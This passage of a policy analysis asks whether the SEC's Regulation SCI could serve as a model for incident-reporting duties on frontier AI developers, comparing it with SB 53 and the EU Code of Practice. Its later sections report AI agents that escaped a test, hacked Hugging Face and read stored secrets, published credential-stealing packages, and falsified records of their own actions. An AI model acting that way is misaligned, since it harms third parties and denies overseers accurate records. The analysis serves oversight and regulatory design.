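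The SEC, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 other pending proposals. It said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act on any of them. The rule's coverage and reporting duties therefore did not change.

The SEC's direction in 2026 makes a similar expansion unlikely soon. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Speaks 2026* (2026) reports that Chairman Paul Atkins and Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda called at the agency's annual conference for fewer compliance burdens and for clear rules in place of "regulation by enforcement". A fine as large as the ICE penalty for a similar delay also looks less likely, because both critics of that penalty are among the agency's leaders. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* highlighted executive pay disclosure, brokers' record-keeping and cryptocurrency as priorities, not the reliability of exchange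 technology.

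## Which of its duties would work for AI developers?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply Regulation SCI to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The case for using it as a template is mostly implied. Writers on AI policy mention it while arguing for something else, or borrow from financial regulation without naming Regulation SCI.

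### Who cites the rule, and for what

In *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a 2024 report for the think tank Center for American Progress, Phillips and Conner cite Regulation SCI as an example of the SEC's existing power over exchanges' technology. They want the SEC to use that power on exchanges that adopt AI, for instance by requiring them to attack their own AI systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming). They come closer to regulating AI developers when they argue that the council of US financial regulators should consider designating a few AI providers as systemically important if large financial firms come to depend on them. At the time, the council had used its designation power only on eight clearing houses.

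SIFMA (2026) also treats the rule as a model, but for platforms that trade tokenised securities, which are shares or bonds recorded on a blockchain.

Other writers mention the rule to criticise it. Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, lists it among regulations that rely on controls inside each firm to address risks that arise between firms. Such risks can build up even if no algorithm malfunctions or is misused. Taiwo, Akinsola and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Its Applications*, make the same objection in a passage that closely follows Svetlova's.

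The objection describes the Flash Crash well, but it applies less well to Regulation SCI than to the other rules on Svetlova's list. The controls Svetlova describes, such as order limits and emergency switches for trading algorithms, are duties of trading firms, which Regulation SCI does not cover. The rule is also not limited to firms in isolation, since the SEC collects notices from all covered firms and makes them test their disaster plans together.

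People who design incident rules for AI more often look to other industries. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-sciences research. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites nuclear and aviation agreements and, from finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act.

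The closest proposal modeled on US financial regulation is for a private body that would write and enforce rules for AI developers under federal supervision, as FINRA does for broker-dealers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how it could work. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have backed similar plans, and Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop one in which the body would report to the SEC. Thomas thinks the SEC has unmatched experience supervising such bodies but lacks the expertise to test models for cyber or biological dangers. Thomas does not mention Regulation SCI, although FINRA is subject to it.

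### The duties side by side

By August 2026, three US states had enacted laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

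The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require incident reports from developers above the same computing threshold. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill also provides for independent audits and an emergency power, and would override some state law.

One of the EU's two sets of reporting duties requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets out the details. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code.

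The other set of rules covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting period starts once the provider knows of a possible serious incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The provider may file an incomplete report first, much as an exchange may under Regulation SCI. Shelby (2026) reports in *The AI Resilience Gap* that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to defer the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

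| Duty | Regulation SCI | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Managers have a reasonable basis to conclude that an SCI event has occurred, with or without harm | Developer discovers a critical safety incident, which usually means a death or injury | Model directly or indirectly led to serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| First deadline | Immediate notice, then a written one within 24 hours, unless the impact is negligible | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (RAISE Act: 72 hours) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
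| Follow-up reports | Regular updates, an interim report after 30 days if needed, and a final report | None; amended reports are optional | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Notice to users | Prompt notice to affected members, or to all members after a major event | None; the state publishes an annual summary | Developer tells users how to report incidents |
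| Testing | Tests of every change before it goes live, and yearly disaster tests | Developer must follow the risk assessments in its own published framework | Model evaluations with adequate access, time and staff |
| Outside review | Yearly review by objective reviewers, who may be employees | Framework describes how the developer uses third parties | Independent evaluators for most new frontier models |
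| Change reports | Quarterly report on material changes | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Report of evaluation results |

The Code comes closest to Regulation SCI because it also requires a series of reports ending with a root cause analysis. SB 53 requires the developer to report only the date, a brief account of what happened, the grounds for treating it as reportable and whether the model was in internal use. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not authorize the state's emergency office to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

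### Outages and intrusions

Duties on outages would work well for AI developers, because an outage at a chatbot is much like one at an exchange. A developer can estimate demand, stress-test its capacity, keep a backup in another region and tell customers when service will return. The AI laws in the table barely address outages. The Code covers an outage only if it leads to one of the listed harms, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

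Shelby describes this as a gap between two kinds of regulation. Most AI rules deal with whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, while financial resilience rules deal with whether a service can continue when a system fails. A bank could use an AI model that passes every test of the first kind and still be unable to provide a service if the model's only supplier went offline. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, about three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI. Roughly a sixth of the uses involved foundation models, which are general-purpose models that only a few companies supply.

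Few AI outages would be as serious as the Nasdaq processor failure of 2013, because most people who lose access to one chatbot can use another. Shelby proposes that firms rank their AI systems by how critical each is and how easily they could replace it, which resembles the SEC's test for a critical SCI system. A developer would struggle to do this ranking alone because it may not know which bank or hospital has built an essential service on its model without a fallback.

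The rule on intrusions may be the easiest to transfer. Regulation SCI treats any unauthorised entry as an event, whatever the intruder does next. SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only if the theft leads to death or injury. A thief could wait months before using the weights, so a state that learns of the theft only after someone is harmed loses its chance to respond earlier. LawAI recommends requiring developers to report the theft when it occurs.

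### Tests, reviews and change reports

The preventive duties need more adjustment. An exchange can test new software against its own rulebook before using it. AI developers also test models before release, but Wei and Heim (2025) warn in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that early checks may miss some incidents. Models can show unexpected abilities after release, and people use them in so many fields that developers cannot foresee every kind of harm.

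The EU Code is already stricter than Regulation SCI on outside review. Kodama and Chen report that signatories must bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days. Leading developers release new models every few months, so Regulation SCI's schedule of yearly reviews and penetration tests every three years would be too infrequent.

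A quarterly report on material changes would be easy to copy, but it would go to the regulator, which can usually wait, rather than to customers, who need to know about a change before it happens. Shelby notes that when a supplier alters a model, a customer's service may keep responding on time while its answers get worse.

These reports also depend on the firm's own judgement of what is material. SB 53 has a similar weakness, according to LawAI, because a developer can limit what the state learns about internal use by assessing the risks less thoroughly.

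### Harm without a malfunction

Regulation SCI measures a system against its normal operation, the law and the firm's own rules. Those comparisons are difficult for a general-purpose model.

A model can work as designed and still cause harm. Shelby gives the example of a credit-scoring model at a firm that gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time and every availability measure looks healthy, but its decisions become less and less accurate. A manager who watched only those measures would have no reason to think anything was wrong. Wei and Heim avoid this problem by defining incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", so nobody has to show that a system broke.

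The credit model's accuracy can at least be judged by whether borrowers repay. Many uses of a chatbot have no agreed specification, and the same question can produce different answers. Shelby suggests that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a service must be to count as having failed. The SEC gave exchanges similar advice about defining normal operation. This should work for a single use such as credit scoring, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot set a limit for every use its customers invent.

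SB 53 partly substitutes for an exchange's rulebook. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and breaching that framework can cost them up to $1 million. Such a breach resembles a systems compliance issue. However, developers write their own frameworks and can make the commitments vague enough that they are hard to breach.

Regulation SCI offers little guidance on misuse by customers. If a trader manipulates prices on an exchange whose computers are working properly, the exchange has not suffered an SCI event. Lawmakers want to know when somebody uses a model to plan an attack, but SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. LawAI would lower it to one death or serious injury, or substantial property damage, if a model played a material part and the case fell into one of a few dangerous categories, such as biological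 weapons and cyberattacks. That threshold is better, though developers and regulators would still argue about how much a chatbot's advice contributed to a crime.

Outsiders may also see harm from an AI model before its developer does, because the model may be running on somebody else's computers, whereas an exchange usually notices its own outage. The EU Code requires signatories to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to let users and third parties report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). An AI version of Regulation SCI would need a similar duty, because the regulation's deadlines start only when the firm's managers have grounds to act.

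### When a test becomes the incident

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, but it did not know whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset and involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI then said that its own models had carried out the attack during a test for which it had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

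OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports the following month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). The agents, AI models that act on their own through software tools, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives these figures and adds that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. According to LawAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack, and some falsified the records of their own actions.

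A rule limited to live systems, as Regulation SCI mostly is, would miss much of this. The SEC's worry that reporting duties would discourage testing also applies to AI. But its view that faults in test systems matter less to outsiders does not hold when the system being tested can reach the internet and attack another company.

Regulation SCI would have covered some of what happened, since a poorly isolated test system can count as an indirect SCI system, and the agents' entry into OpenAI's own systems resembles an intrusion. But SCI events concern the reporting firm's own systems, so a similar rule would have required Hugging Face, not OpenAI, to report the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

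An earlier incident shows the gap more clearly, because all the damage was on someone else's systems. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

AI law did not work well for these incidents either. According to LawAI, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but not about the RubyGems incident. One reason may be the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which legislators wrote for AI systems before they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticised many of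 the definition's terms as vague.

The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. The basis for reporting GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack was firmer, because OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, during the incident.

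California's SB 53 would often not cover an agent that escaped a test and attacked another company, because nobody had died or been injured. An executive order now directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers loss of control. SB 53 also exempts deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it, which is sensible as long as the test stays contained.

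### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The order of events in 2026 strongly supports early reporting. The RubyGems incident came two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that knew about it could have asked OpenAI how it isolated its tests. If Anthropic and Meta had also reported their incidents promptly, the regulator could have seen that several developers shared the problem. The SEC required immediate notice from exchanges for the same reason.

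The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reports on high-risk systems as an early warning of harmful patterns. Aviation goes further by collecting reports of near misses. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) describes a US programme that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report them without fear of discipline, except for gross negligence.

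LawAI wants AI developers to report near misses too, and suggests protection from sanctions for those who do. The EU Code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That provision addresses NYSE's objection that reporting a compliance issue under Regulation SCI amounted to admitting a violation.

Early reports help only if they reach people who can act on them. An exchange can notify its members, but a similar duty for AI developers might not have reached Hugging Face, which was a bystander to OpenAI's test. Confidentiality is another obstacle. Gupta and colleagues found that public databases of AI incidents omitted several trading incidents, partly because financial firms report such events privately to regulators. LawAI's proposal would let California send confidential alerts to developers exposed to a reported weakness and publish anonymised findings.

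The main objection to early reporting is that it would flood regulators. Exchanges raised it against Regulation SCI, and it is stronger for AI because developers run many tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. Regulators may also lack the staff to sort the reports. The SEC had inspected exchange technology for 25 years before it adopted its rule, whereas under SB 53, reports go to an emergency-response office. Thomas estimates that a first-rate AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress would let an agency pay.

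Clear triggers would reduce excessive reporting. One of SB 53's incident categories depends on whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI says no developer can judge with confidence. LawAI would replace such judgements with events that staff can observe, such as a model evading its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Gupta and colleagues prefer numerical thresholds. For AI trading systems, they would count only trades that move a price by more than 5% or take volume more than 20% above or below its 30-day average. They tested their design on synthetic data, so it is unclear how many reports these thresholds would produce. Chatbots also have no obvious equivalent of price or volume.

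A developer could use a quarterly list, like the SEC's for de minimis events, to report an agent's failed attempts to leave a test environment, and notify the regulator at once if an agent got out. Events would then be sorted by whether a system's effects stayed contained, whether or not the system was in live use. The developer would still classify its own events, and the Options Clearing Corporation's misclassified shortfall shows the risk of that. However, an escape may be easier to check than a firm's estimate of impact, because a victim such as Hugging Face has its own records.
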